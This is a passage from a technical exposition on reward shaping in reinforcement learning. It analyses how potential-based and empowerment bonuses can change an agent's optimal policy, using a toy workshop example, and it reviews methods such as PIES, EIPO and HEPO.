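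−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

The second part is a bonus for being in states with high potential. With Φ = βE, the agent receives (1 − γ)βE for every state it reaches, so a term that seems to reward the agent only for gaining control also rewards it for having control.

In the workshop, the plain gain is β for entering, zero for moving between benches and −2β for finishing from a bench. An agent that stays forever collects β. An agent that makes k stops and then finishes collects

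β + 0.9ᵏ(1 − 2β),

and the formula also covers finishing at once, with k = 0 and a return of 1 − β. If β is below 0.5, the bracket is positive and every delay costs the agent something. If β is above 0.5, the bracket is negative, every delay helps, and the agent does best by staying in the workshop.

Raising γ towards 1 doesn't remove the problem. With γ = 0.99, the hidden bonus at a bench falls from 0.2β to 0.02β a step, but the agent discounts later bonuses less, so an endless stay is still worth 2β in hidden bonus. The threshold is 0.5 for every γ below 1.

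Grześ lists the plain difference in potential among the forms that lose the guarantee, because a designer could make such a term safe only by fitting it to particular transition probabilities. The same error is easy to make with other intrinsic rewards. Lidayan and colleagues note that information gain, the drop in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works, is a potential-based reward only when γ is 1. Its potential is minus the remaining uncertainty, so with discounting it includes an extra term that penalizes the agent at every step for that uncertainty.

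### Potentials that change during training

A designer can calculate empowerment exactly in a small grid, but in larger problems the agent has to learn an estimate, which changes during training. The potential of a given bench may be 2β at one moment and β at the next. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, noted that existing proofs assumed fixed potentials, and extended the guarantee to potentials that vary over time. Their shaping reward is

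F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where t is the time at which the agent arrives in s, and t + 1 the time at which it arrives in s′. The sum still telescopes, because the amount that the agent gains on arriving in a state is the amount it loses on leaving. The estimate itself can be badly wrong, since the theorem allows any bounded potential.

The obvious implementation instead evaluates both states with the latest estimate. If the estimate for s′ changes between arrival and departure, γ times the drop in its potential remains in the return. Suppose the estimate for B1 falls from 2 bits to 1 while the agent is there, and the estimate for S remains at 1. The agent receives 0.8β on entering and 1 − β on finishing, for a discounted return of 0.8β + 0.9(1 − β) = 0.9 − 0.1β. Finishing at once returns 1 − β, so the detour is better for β above about 0.11. Devlin and Kudenko's rule subtracts the same 2β on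 departure that it used on arrival, so the detour correctly returns 0.9 − β. If the estimate rises instead, the agent is penalized for having visited the state, which matters when the best route for the task passes through it. In either case, the error disappears once the estimate stops changing.

Even with the correct rule, the guarantee applies only to action values compared at the same time. At time t, shaping lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φₜ(s), but a learning agent's estimates date from different times. If the agent last tried one action when Φ(s) was 0.5 and another when Φ(s) was 0.7, the two stored values differ by an extra 0.2 unrelated to the task. In the workshop, this would be enough to hide the 0.1 advantage of finishing until the agent tried both actions again.

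Lidayan and colleagues note that Devlin and Kudenko's proof also omits episodes that end. In such episodes the last potential remains in the return, whatever the estimate is at that time. Grześ says that his remedy of setting it to zero also works for changing potentials. Forbes and colleagues combine the two cases in one sufficient condition. Shaping preserves the optimum if, at every step t, the expected value of γⁿ⁻ᵗΦₙ − Φₜ does not depend on the action the agent takes at that step. Here Φₜ is the potential at step t, which may depend on anything, and n is the step at which the episode ends.

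### Potentials that depend on actions

A potential over states can tell the agent where to be, but not what to do there. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore extended potentials to pairs of a state and an action. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. Its sum still telescopes, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), which is different for each action:

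Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

To recover the right choice, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to the shaped values whenever it compares actions. Otherwise, even good advice can lead it to the wrong action. Suppose a designer wants the agent in the workshop to finish, and so sets Φ(S, finish) = 0.2 and all other potentials to zero. The shaped value of finishing is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while entering is still worth 0.9, so an agent that picks the higher shaped value will enter.

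Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, aimed to turn any reward function into a potential without losing the guarantee. Let A(s, a) be the extra reward that an adviser would like to give. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a second value function Φ, for which the reward is −A. Once Φ has converged, it satisfies

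Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γ × the expected value of Φ(s′, a′),

and rearranging this shows that the expected shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals A(s, a). The agent thus receives the adviser's reward in the form of a potential difference. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the shaped values differ from the true ones only by the initial potential Φ₀, so that an agent which starts with Φ₀ = 0 needs no correction.

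A method whose shaping reward converges to an arbitrary reward A cannot guarantee that the task optimum is preserved, because the agent ends up maximising R + A, which can have a different optimum from R. If A were the empowerment bonus βE(s), for example, the method would turn the bonus into a potential, but the agent would still receive the same bonus on average.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, located the error in the proof. The values at time t differ by the current potential Φₜ(s, a), so the initial potential is the right correction only for the first action. They tested this on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser who rewarded moves away from it. The agent using the 2015 method never settled on the optimal policy, even when they raised its initial rate of random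 exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5. The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they used only helpful advice, which did speed up learning.

Adding the current Φₜ back when choosing actions restores the guarantee, and the corrected agent found the optimal policy despite the bad advice. When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the timing mismatch described above. If the advice is always positive, Φ becomes increasingly negative during training. The agent's stored values reflect earlier, less negative potentials, so adding the latest one subtracts too much from the actions the adviser recommends. They then proposed a different method that keeps the advice out of the reward and gradually reduces its influence to zero.

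### Agents that fall short of the optimum

The theorem concerns which policies are best under R + F, but a neural network rarely finds one of them in a finite amount of training. Shaping doesn't change how far a given policy falls short on the task, but it can affect which policy the agent reaches by the end of training, so the final shortfall may be larger or smaller than without shaping.

Lidayan and colleagues give a bound for one kind of imperfect agent, which maximises its shaped return exactly but looks only k steps ahead. Let Φmax be the largest absolute value of the potential. The agent's k-step regret is the amount by which its task return over those k steps falls short of the best possible, and it is at most

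2γᵏΦmax.

The proof uses the same leftover term, γᵏΦ(sₖ), as the proof for episodes that end. The agent maximises the expected value of J + γᵏΦ(sₖ), where J is the task return over k steps. If it picks a policy with a lower expected J than the best one, the difference in expected γᵏΦ(sₖ) must make up for the loss. Since Φ lies between −Φmax and Φmax, this difference, and therefore the loss, cannot exceed 2γᵏΦmax.

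Empowerment is never negative, so for Φ = βE the difference is at most γᵏΦmax, half the general bound. In the workshop, Φmax is 2β, so for k = 2 the bound is 0.81 × 2β = 1.62β. The agent gives up the task reward of 1 as soon as 1.62β reaches 1, so the halved bound cannot be tightened.

One-step empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so the designer can bound Φmax in advance. With four actions and β = 0.1, Φmax is at most 0.2. To bring the general bound below 0.01, the agent must then look 36 steps ahead if γ is 0.9, and 368 steps if γ is 0.99. To bound regret over the whole future, Lidayan and colleagues add a term for the task reward that the agent ignores beyond its horizon, a loss that an agent without shaping would also face.

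The bound describes the worst case, but the leftover term γᵏΦ(sₖ) can also help. If Φ equals V\*, then J + γᵏV\*(sₖ) is the full return from acting optimally after step k, and the agent chooses correctly for any k. For a planner that searches to a fixed depth, the potential can affect the decision only through this term. Setting it to zero removes both the distortion and the guidance, and Grześ accepts that planners need a non-zero potential at the end of their search.

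No such bound covers a network still in training, and the experimental evidence is discouraging. In 2025, Forbes and colleagues trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with random network distillation, a novelty bonus based on one network's error in predicting the output of a second, fixed network. They compared the plain bonus with three methods for using it without changing the task optimum. None of the three outperformed the plain bonus, even though it is known to distort behaviour in this game by leading agents to seek out danger, or "dance with skulls".

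## Empowerment paid as a bonus in every state

A missing discount factor adds a small, hidden reward for having control, while the empowerment bonus βE(s) adds the full reward explicitly. The bonus isn't subtracted when the agent leaves the state, so the sum doesn't telescope, and a policy that spends longer in well-connected states collects more. Leibfried and colleagues weight both parts of the reward, αR + βE, but only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best, so it is enough to vary β.

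### When the bonus is harmless

Write W^π(s) for the expected discounted sum of empowerment, E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …, that the agent collects from state s under policy π. Its total value is then

V′^π(s) = V^π(s) + βW^π(s).

With the dynamics fixed, the bonus preserves the task optimum for every task reward if and only if, from each state s, all policies collect the same discounted total of empowerment, W^π(s). If they do, the bonus adds the same constant to every policy's value from that state, so their ranking doesn't change for any task reward. If two policies collect different totals from some state, let the task reward be zero everywhere. Both policies are then optimal for the task, but the one that collects less empowerment is not optimal for R + βE.

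The converse can also be shown with a nonzero task reward. Suppose the two policies are deterministic, their empowerment totals differ by D, and the agent gets a small task reward ε for each action that agrees with the less empowered policy. That policy earns the most task reward possible, ε/(1 − γ), but the other still has the higher sum of task reward and bonus if ε is below (1 − γ)βD.

A designer who knew W could check the criterion state by state. W(s) equals E(s) plus γ times the expected W of the next state, so the expected W of the next state must be the same for every action available in s. This is the averaged potential form that Skalse and colleagues derived for fixed dynamics, with Φ = −βW.

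Uniform empowerment satisfies the criterion in a task that never ends. On a grid without walls whose edges wrap around, every cell has the open-ground value of 2.32 bits, so the agent collects 23.2 bits in total at γ = 0.9 under any policy. Adding a single wall to this grid breaks the criterion. Empowerment can vary and still satisfy the criterion if the agent can't influence the variation, as in a game where the number of distinct outcomes depends only on the turn. But a uniform bonus gives the agent no reason to seek out one state over another, and designers use empowerment because it differs between states.

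### The bonus in the workshop

In the workshop, S has 1 bit of empowerment, each bench has 2 and G has 0. An agent that finishes at once collects β in S and 1 at the goal. An agent that never leaves collects β in S and then 2β at every later step, which adds up to β + 18β = 19β. An agent that stops at k benches and then finishes collects

19β + 0.9ᵏ(1 − 18β).

If β is below 1/18 (about 0.056), the bracket is positive, so each stop lowers the total and the agent does best by finishing at once. Above 1/18, each stop raises the total, and the best policy is never to finish.

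| Behaviour from S | Task return | Total at β = 0.05 | Total at β = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Stop at one bench, then finish | 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.068 |
| Never leave the workshop | 0 | 0.95 | 1.14 |

Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.06 takes the agent from the full task return to none of it. No weight in between makes the agent stop once or twice and then finish, because whenever one stop is worth making, the next one is too.

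For a general discount factor, a one-step stop costs 1 − γ in task return and brings in γ × 2β. The agent therefore stops finishing once β exceeds

(1 − γ)/(2γ).

This agrees with the threshold of 0.5 for the plain gain in empowerment. The implicit bonus in that term is equivalent to an empowerment bonus of weight β(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9 this weight is β/9, which reaches 1/18 when β is 0.5.

The empowerment of S doesn't appear in the formula because the agent collects it whatever it does next. The threshold would be the same if S had 2 bits like the benches. The distortion therefore arises because reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the bonus, not because S differs from the workshop. Any reward that is positive at every step, even one that is the same in every state, has this effect in a task that ends.

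An agent with a higher γ gives up more bonus by finishing. The lost bonus is worth 2βγ/(1 − γ), which is 18β at γ = 0.9, 198β at γ = 0.99 and 1,998β at γ = 0.999, while the reward for finishing stays at 1. The threshold for β therefore falls from 0.056 to about 0.005 and then 0.0005. Designers usually raise γ so that an agent will pursue distant goals, but here raising it makes the agent less willing to take a reward that is one move away.

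The threshold is much higher if the task repeats. Suppose finishing gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to S. An agent that always finishes collects 1 + β at every step, so it no longer gives up an endless stream of bonuses for a single reward. Finishing is then optimal for any β below 1/γ. This threshold is 1.11 at γ = 0.9, twenty times the earlier one, and it never falls below 1, however close γ is to 1.

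Subtracting a constant from the bonus fixes this example, but it can make the agent end other episodes too soon. With β(E(s) − 2), a bench gives 0 and S gives −β, so finishing returns 1 − β, staying returns −β, and finishing is best at any weight. However, the term penalises the agent for every step in a state with less than 2 bits. Suppose a corridor has 1 bit per cell, an exit with no reward beside the first cell, and a goal six moves away. Walking to the goal earns 0.9⁵ = 0.59 in task return but incurs 3.69β more in penalties than leaving at once. Above a weight of 0.16, the agent therefore takes the exit.

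### How much task return the agent can lose

Let π′ be optimal for R + βE and π\* be optimal for the task. Since π′ has the highest total value,

V^π′(s) + βW^π′(s) ≥ V\*(s) + βW^π\*(s),

and therefore

V\*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ β[W^π′(s) − W^π\*(s)].

The agent gives up task return only in exchange for at least as much bonus. If Emax is the highest empowerment of any state, no policy can collect more than Emax/(1 − γ) in total, and none can collect less than zero. The task loss is therefore at most

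βEmax/(1 − γ).

In the workshop this bound is 20β. Both policies receive the same bonus in s, and their bonuses can differ only from the next step on, so the bound can be multiplied by γ, which reduces it to 18β. At β = 1/18 this tighter bound is 1, and the agent is indifferent between finishing and staying. It may then stay for ever and lose exactly 1, so no better bound is possible from β, γ and Emax alone.

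As γ approaches 1 and the agent looks further ahead, the bound for a potential shrinks but the bound for the bonus grows without limit.

With four actions, Emax is at most 2 bits. At γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss below 0.01 requires a weight of at most 0.00005. The agent in the workshop goes wrong at a weight 100 times larger, so the guarantee requires a much smaller weight than this case needs.

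If training is imperfect and the final policy falls short of the best total by η, the same argument limits the task loss to η + γβEmax/(1 − γ). A designer can't observe η, but the formula separates the loss due to training from the loss due to the objective.

### A weight that only breaks ties

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a small enough weight causes no loss at all. There are only finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state. Let δ be the smallest non-zero amount by which any of them falls short of V\* in any state. A policy that is optimal for R + βE loses at most γβEmax/(1 − γ). If this is less than δ, the loss has to be zero, because no policy loses an amount between zero and δ. Any positive weight below

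δ(1 − γ)/(γEmax)

therefore leaves the agent with policies that are all optimal for the task. This preserves the optimum in the subset sense.

In the workshop, the loss from a single stop is δ = 0.1, so the formula gives a threshold of 1/180. The true threshold is ten times higher. The formula is conservative because it compares the smallest possible loss with the largest possible bonus, and no policy in the workshop has both. The smallest loss comes from a single stop, which earns a bonus of only 1.8β, while the largest bonus, 18β, requires staying forever.

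Among the optimal policies, the agent picks those that collect the most empowerment. Suppose G stays locked for ten steps, and the agent can wait at either S or a bench without losing time. For every positive weight up to the threshold, it waits at a bench, where it has more distinct next states. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.000001 doesn't weaken this behaviour. A small weight limits how much task return the agent will give up for control, but not how much control it will acquire when it can do so without losing any.

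Choosing a weight below the threshold is difficult because δ depends on the values of the best policy and the next-best policies, which a designer would know only after solving the task. The safe weight can also vary widely between states of the same environment. With γ = 0.99, an agent at a bench next to the goal finishes for any β below about 0.005. If the goal is instead at the end of a corridor of 500 cells with 1 bit each, the discounted value of the reward from the bench is less than 0.007, and a delay of one step reduces that value by less than 0.0001. The agent then sets off only if β is below about 0.00007.

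In continuous problems, there may be no positive weight β on empowerment that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose the agent chooses a number x, such as a speed, and its task return is −x², while its empowerment total rises as cx. The task return is highest at x = 0, but the task return plus β times the empowerment total is highest at x = βc/2, which differs from 0 for every positive β. The resulting loss in task return is β²c²/4, so a tenfold reduction in β cuts the loss a hundredfold, and a designer can make it negligible by choosing a small enough β.

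The bonus can still guide learning when its weight is tiny. Until the agent finds some task reward, it learns from the bonus alone, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which action has the highest value. During that period, an agent that starts with estimates of zero and always takes the action that looks best would behave identically at β = 1 and β = 0.0001. The bonus would give much less guidance at the smaller weight to agents whose action probabilities depend on the size of the values, or that learn from noisy estimates.

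### Choosing a fixed weight by trial

Designers usually try several weights, train an agent with each and keep the one with the best task score. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, describe a variant in which the designer lowers the weight until the unwanted behaviour disappears. They object that this may also remove the benefit of the intrinsic reward, and that it doesn't in general guarantee the task optimum. A designer who doesn't know the best achievable score also can't tell from an agent's score whether it falls short.

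Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tested how well such a search works on Atari games. They used the novelty bonus from random network distillation as the intrinsic reward. They picked a few games in which the bonus had helped and a few in which it had hurt, then tried several weights in each, scaled to the relative size of the bonus and the game reward. No weight improved results consistently. A bonus about as large as the game reward helped a great deal in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. The difficulty of exploration didn't predict the best weight either. *James Bond* counts as an easy game to explore, yet a large bonus worked better there than a small one.

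Empowerment is likely to be harder to weight than novelty. Novelty bonuses tend to shrink during training even at a fixed weight, but a bench still has 2 bits of empowerment on the millionth visit. A designer who wants an empowerment bonus to have less influence later in training has to reduce that influence deliberately.

### Letting the weight fall to zero

If β reaches zero before training ends, the agent trains on the task reward alone from then on. Any guarantee that the learning algorithm finds an optimal policy then applies to the task itself, provided that enough training remains and the agent still explores. This holds no matter how misleading the bonus was at the start.

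Behboudian and colleagues built their replacement for the flawed 2015 advice method on this principle and called it Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping, or PIES. The agent keeps two tables of estimates. One, Q(s, a), records the expected task return. The other, which we can call U(s, a), records the expected discounted sum of whatever reward the adviser gives. (The original formulas store this second table with its sign reversed.) When the agent acts greedily, it takes the action with the highest value of

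Q(s, a) + ξU(s, a),

where ξ is a weight that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. For an empowerment bonus, the adviser's reward would be βE(s), and U would be an estimate of βW.

The task reward is unaltered, so the bonus never enters the task table directly. If a designer instead reduced β in a single summed reward, the agent would still have to unlearn the bonuses already stored in its estimates. The bonus still affects the task table indirectly, because the experiments used Sarsa, which estimates the value of what the agent actually does. While ξ is large, Q records the task return of behaviour that follows the advice, and it settles on the right values only as ξ goes to zero.

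They first tried PIES on the two-by-two grid that had exposed the earlier flaw. The agent found the optimal policy even when the adviser rewarded moves away from the goal, and learned slightly faster when the adviser rewarded moves towards it. They then tested PIES on a 20-by-20 grid, with advice to move right or down towards the goal, and on balancing a pole on a cart, with advice to push in the direction the pole leans. PIES learned faster than both Sarsa without advice and the corrected version of the old method, averaged over 50 runs on the grid and 30 with the pole. Both larger tests used only good advice, so the evidence that PIES recovers from bad advice comes only from the two-by-two grid.

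The best decay speed depended on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the best value of C was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice, the lowest and highest values tried. An empowerment bonus can be good advice early on and bad advice near the goal, which makes the decay speed hard to choose. In the workshop, suppose β starts at 1 and falls linearly to zero. At γ = 0.9, the combined objective favours staying at the benches until β drops below 1/18, which happens 94 per cent of the way through the decay. At γ = 0.99, it favours staying until 99.5 per cent of the way through. A designer who sees no improvement halfway through might wrongly conclude that the decay has failed.

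Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the fixed schedule. Before each episode, their agent chooses whether to follow the advice or its own estimates of task return, and afterwards it records how well the episode went. Simply favouring whichever choice has done better so far is risky, because advice can pay off at once while the agent's own policy is still poor but improving. They offer three rules:

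- Lazy PIES picks either option with equal probability until the average return from following the advice falls below the average from the agent's own policy. It then drops the advice for good.
- Racing PIES also alternates at random, but a small neural network extrapolates the future returns of each option, on the assumption that returns only rise with practice. The agent drops the advice when even an optimistic estimate for it lies below a pessimistic one for its own policy.
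- UCB-PIES follows the option with the higher optimistic estimate in each episode.

The test most relevant to empowerment used advice that was helpful but pointed to the wrong place. On a 20-by-20 grid, reaching the goal earned 100 and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The adviser rewarded moves east, which led to a nearer exit worth only 5. An agent that mostly chose whichever option had the better record kept following the advice to the exit. UCB-PIES found the real goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice, and Racing PIES found it more slowly. Avoiding a fixed schedule requires assuming that returns rise steadily, which is often untrue when training neural networks. The confidence estimates also treat successive predictions from overlapping data as independent, and the method's handling of uncertainty needs work, according to the paper.

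An even simpler method is to switch once the agent starts succeeding. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* states that its algorithm does not in theory produce the optimal policy, and suggests switching to the ordinary task gradient once the main policy begins to earn reward. This keeps the intrinsic reward in place until the agent finds task reward, though the first reward it finds may be a poor one.

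Forbes, Gupta and colleagues later pointed out a more basic weakness. PIES preserves the optimum by removing the added reward from part of training, which leaves the agent without guidance in those episodes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues found that scores fell sharply as the weight of the novelty bonus neared zero, and they never recovered. PIES guarantees that the best policy for the final objective is also optimal for the original task, but the agent may still fail to find that policy, or even to keep a good one, when rewards become sparse again.

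### Adjusting the weight with a constraint

Chen and colleagues let the algorithm raise or lower the weight during training. They require the agent to maximise the sum of task and intrinsic reward, but only over policies that earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. An exact solution would have the highest intrinsic return of any task-optimal policy. A sufficiently small fixed weight would also select such a policy, given the same starting states.

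The best possible task return is unknown, so their algorithm, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), estimates it with a second policy. The *task policy* learns from task reward alone. The *mixed policy* learns from

(1 + α)R + intrinsic reward,

where α is a number of at least zero that measures how strongly the constraint presses. Dividing by 1 + α shows that this is equivalent to giving the intrinsic reward a weight of β/(1 + α). In the workshop with β = 1, the agent finishes once α exceeds 17, or 197 at γ = 0.99.

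Training alternates between two stages. In one, the mixed policy acts in the environment and the algorithm uses the recorded runs to improve the task policy. In the other, the task policy acts and the algorithm improves the mixed policy. Each policy learns from the other's runs, which saves data. This works only while the two policies choose actions with similar probabilities, so the update limits how much they can differ. The algorithm changes stage when its objective stops improving. After each stage that trains the mixed policy, it compares the task reward the two policies earn. It raises α if the mixed policy earns less, which reduces the weight of the intrinsic reward, and lowers α if the mixed policy earns more.

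If the task policy were optimal, α could never go down, because no other policy could earn more task reward. In practice, the task policy is only the best the algorithm has found so far, so the mixed policy can earn more. When it does, the algorithm lowers α, on the assumption that exploration is helping.

A small navigation game illustrates the mechanism. The agent earns 1 for each step at a spot near the top of the map, while objects that change position in every episode keep a corridor at the bottom always novel. Over five runs, agents trained on the plain sum were distracted by the corridor and did worse than agents trained on task reward alone. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell for roughly the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent discovered the reward, and rose after about a million steps.

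The main test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game. Chen and colleagues scored each run by its median task return over the last hundred episodes, then estimated the probability that one method outscores another across the games. For the plain RND bonus against no bonus, this was 0.49, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52, so the bonus gave no overall advantage. For EIPO against no bonus, it was 0.65, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.67. EIPO also beat a bonus that decayed on a fixed schedule, with a probability of 0.59. In most games α rose during training, which is consistent with a decaying bonus weight, but in some, such as *Carnival*, it fell late in training and the score jumped.

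EIPO's advantage is less clear on the games where the novelty bonus helps most. Its mean normalised score on them was 436, against 427 for a fixed weight with the same normalisation of game rewards, and both confidence intervals ran from around 100 to over 850. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used a different curiosity reward. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether this was because that reward was worse or because their settings for α were tuned to RND. None of these tests used empowerment as the bonus.

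The constraint protects task performance only to the extent that the task policy performs the task well. If the task policy has never found any reward, a mixed policy that also earns nothing satisfies the constraint. This is most likely in sparse-reward tasks, where designers most want an intrinsic reward. Forbes and colleagues therefore count EIPO among the methods that reduce the distortion but do not guarantee that the set of optimal policies stays the same.

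Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, question whether designers should aim for that guarantee. They argue that an agent that never reaches the optimum may do worse with a policy-invariant reward than with a biased one. Their method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), keeps the multiplier α but changes the reference to a policy trained on the *added* reward alone. The main policy must earn at least as much task reward as this reference policy, and α rises whenever it earns less. In each round, each policy collects half of the data, and both learn from all of it.

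Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robotics tasks with hand-built helper rewards. They report that it outperformed standard training on those rewards and reached expert-level results even when non-experts wrote the helper rewards. Hand-built helper rewards are designed to encourage progress on the task, so a policy that maximises them is usually a strong baseline.

Empowerment offers no such assurance. In the workshop, the policy that maximises empowerment alone stays at the benches for ever and earns a task return of zero, so every policy meets HEPO's constraint. If α starts at zero, it stays there, and the agent maximises the plain sum R + βE with the original threshold of 1/18. EIPO's reference is stronger here, because a task policy that has found G even once can learn to earn 1, and α will then rise until the mixed policy also finishes.

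## Empowerment built into the objective

A bonus of βE(s) rewards the agent for being in a well-connected state, whatever it does there. The main scheme of Leibfried and colleagues rewards the control that the agent actually exerts. At each step it adds

β log [ p(a | s′, s) / π(a | s) ]

to the task reward, where π is the policy and p(a | s′, s) is the probability of the action given its result. The agent can raise this reward by moving to states where its actions have many distinct outcomes, as with the bonus, but also by choosing among those actions less predictably. Because of this second route, the term affects the task optimum even at weights where a bonus would be harmless.

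### The combined Bellman equation

The reward for a move depends on how often the agent makes it, because p follows from the policy by Bayes' rule:

p(a | s′, s) = P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ P(s′ | s, b) π(b | s), where the sum is over all actions b.

Leibfried and colleagues deal with this by replacing p with a free function q(a | s′, s), which is a guess at the action that may be wrong. They then maximise over π and q together. For any policy, a wrong guess can only lower the expected logarithm, so the best q is the true p and the problem has the same solution as before. Their Bellman operator B takes a set of value estimates V and returns improved ones:

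BV(s) = max over π and q of Σ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) ( β log [q(a | s′, s) / π(a | s)] + γV(s′) ) ].

The outer sum is over actions and the inner one over next states. To find the maximum in each state, an inner loop alternates between two updates, in the manner of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for channel capacity:

- With the policy held fixed, set q to the value that Bayes' rule gives for p.
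- With q held fixed, make π(a | s) proportional to exp( [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]/β + Σ P(s′ | s, a) log q(a | s′, s) ).

For example, in a corner of the grid maze, three of the five actions leave the agent where it is, and the other two lead to different cells. Suppose there is no task reward and all cells have the same value. If the agent starts by giving each action probability 1/5, an observer who sees that it hasn't moved will give each of the three ineffective actions probability 1/3. If the agent moves, the observer knows which action it took. The second update therefore weights each ineffective action by 1/3 and each of the other two by 1, which gives probabilities of 1/9 and 1/3 after normalisation. Each of the three outcomes now has probability 1/3, so the information is log 3, which is the corner's empowerment, and further updates change nothing. Other problems take longer,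 and the error after M rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

An outer loop applies B repeatedly. For fixed π and q, each application multiplies the largest difference between two sets of estimates by at most γ, and taking the maximum preserves this bound. The combined problem therefore has exactly one set of optimal values V\*. Starting from estimates of zero, the error after i rounds is at most γⁱη/(1 − γ), where η is the largest absolute task reward plus β log |A| for |A| actions. In the workshop with β = 0.1, bringing the error below 0.001 takes at most 89 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 1,159 at γ = 0.99.

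This result guarantees convergence to the optimum of the *combined* objective, which may differ from the task optimum. In the workshop with β = 0.1, the value of S converges to 1.13. No policy can earn a task return above 1, so the rest is reward for information. Leibfried and colleagues recover the ordinary Bellman equation only as β goes to zero.

### Action entropy and what the outcome reveals

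Averaged over actions and outcomes, the added term is β times

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s).

The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are, and the second measures how uncertain an observer remains about the action after seeing its result. If an agent presses random buttons on a disconnected control panel, the two entropies are equal, so the term is zero. A plain bonus for action entropy would still reward the agent for pressing them randomly.

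At the other extreme, each action always leads to a different result. The observer can then always tell which action the agent took, so the second entropy is zero and the term reduces to an entropy bonus, βH(A | s). Such bonuses are common in reinforcement learning. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for robot control, is built around one.

An entropy bonus makes the optimal policy random. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives this for a single choice, in language models trained on human feedback. The policy that maximises expected reward plus β times entropy gives each option a probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the option's reward. The exponential is never zero, so even a very bad option keeps some probability. When there are many steps, the same formula applies, but r is replaced by the combined value of taking the action and then continuing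 optimally.

No positive β is small enough to avoid this. Suppose the agent always takes the best action and considers switching, with a small probability ε, to one that is worse by Δ. The switch lowers the expected task return by εΔ and raises the entropy by about ε(1 + log(1/ε)). After weighting by β, the entropy gain exceeds the loss when ε is small enough, because log(1/ε) grows without bound as ε shrinks. So, unlike a fixed bonus in a finite problem, an entropy bonus has no threshold below which the agent's policies all remain optimal for the task.

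Noise can restore a threshold. If the worse action leads only to states that the better action can also reach, the gain from a small deviation is βε times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outcome distributions, a measure of how different they are, and this divergence is finite. For example, if each of two actions leads to its intended state nine times in ten and to the other action's intended state otherwise, the divergence is 1.76 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If one action is worth 0.1 more than the other, always taking it remains optimal for any β up to about 0.057.

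### The workshop with the term built in

Every action in the workshop has a distinct and certain result, so the term is an entropy bonus. The combined value of a bench satisfies

V(B) = β log [ exp(1/β) + 3 exp(0.9V(B)/β) ],

where the first exponential comes from finishing and the other three from moving to a bench. Solving this numerically gives V(B) = 1.024 at β = 0.05 and 1.218 at β = 0.1. From S, the agent finishes at once with probability

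1 / (1 + exp([0.9V(B) − 1]/β)),

which is 0.83 at β = 0.05 and 0.28 at β = 0.1. Once the agent is at a bench, its probability of finishing on the next move is 0.61 and 0.11 respectively.

Randomness accounts for only a small part of this. The entropy term is never negative, so it also rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. Leibfried and colleagues point out that fixing q as the uniform distribution over actions, instead of maximising over it, gives the usual form of entropy regularisation. That form subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions at every step, so the term is at most zero and no longer rewards continuing. In the workshop at β = 0.1, the agent would then finish at once with probability 0.87 instead of 0.28. This subtraction would make no difference in an endless task where every state has the same number of actions.

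The second scheme of Leibfried and colleagues takes its fixed bonus from a policy that maximises information alone. In the workshop, this policy almost never finishes. At a bench it chooses among the three benches with nearly equal probability, which transmits log 3 = 1.10 nats, less than the bench's empowerment of log 4 = 1.39 nats. At S it almost always enters the workshop, so it transmits almost nothing. With these values as the bonus, the agent finishes at once for β below about 0.101 and never finishes for β above it. With βE(s) as the bonus, the threshold is 0.080 in natural units.

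| Form of the term | Task return at β = 0.05 | Task return at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the objective | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Information of the empowerment-seeking policy, as a fixed bonus | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus of βE(s) | 1 | 0 |

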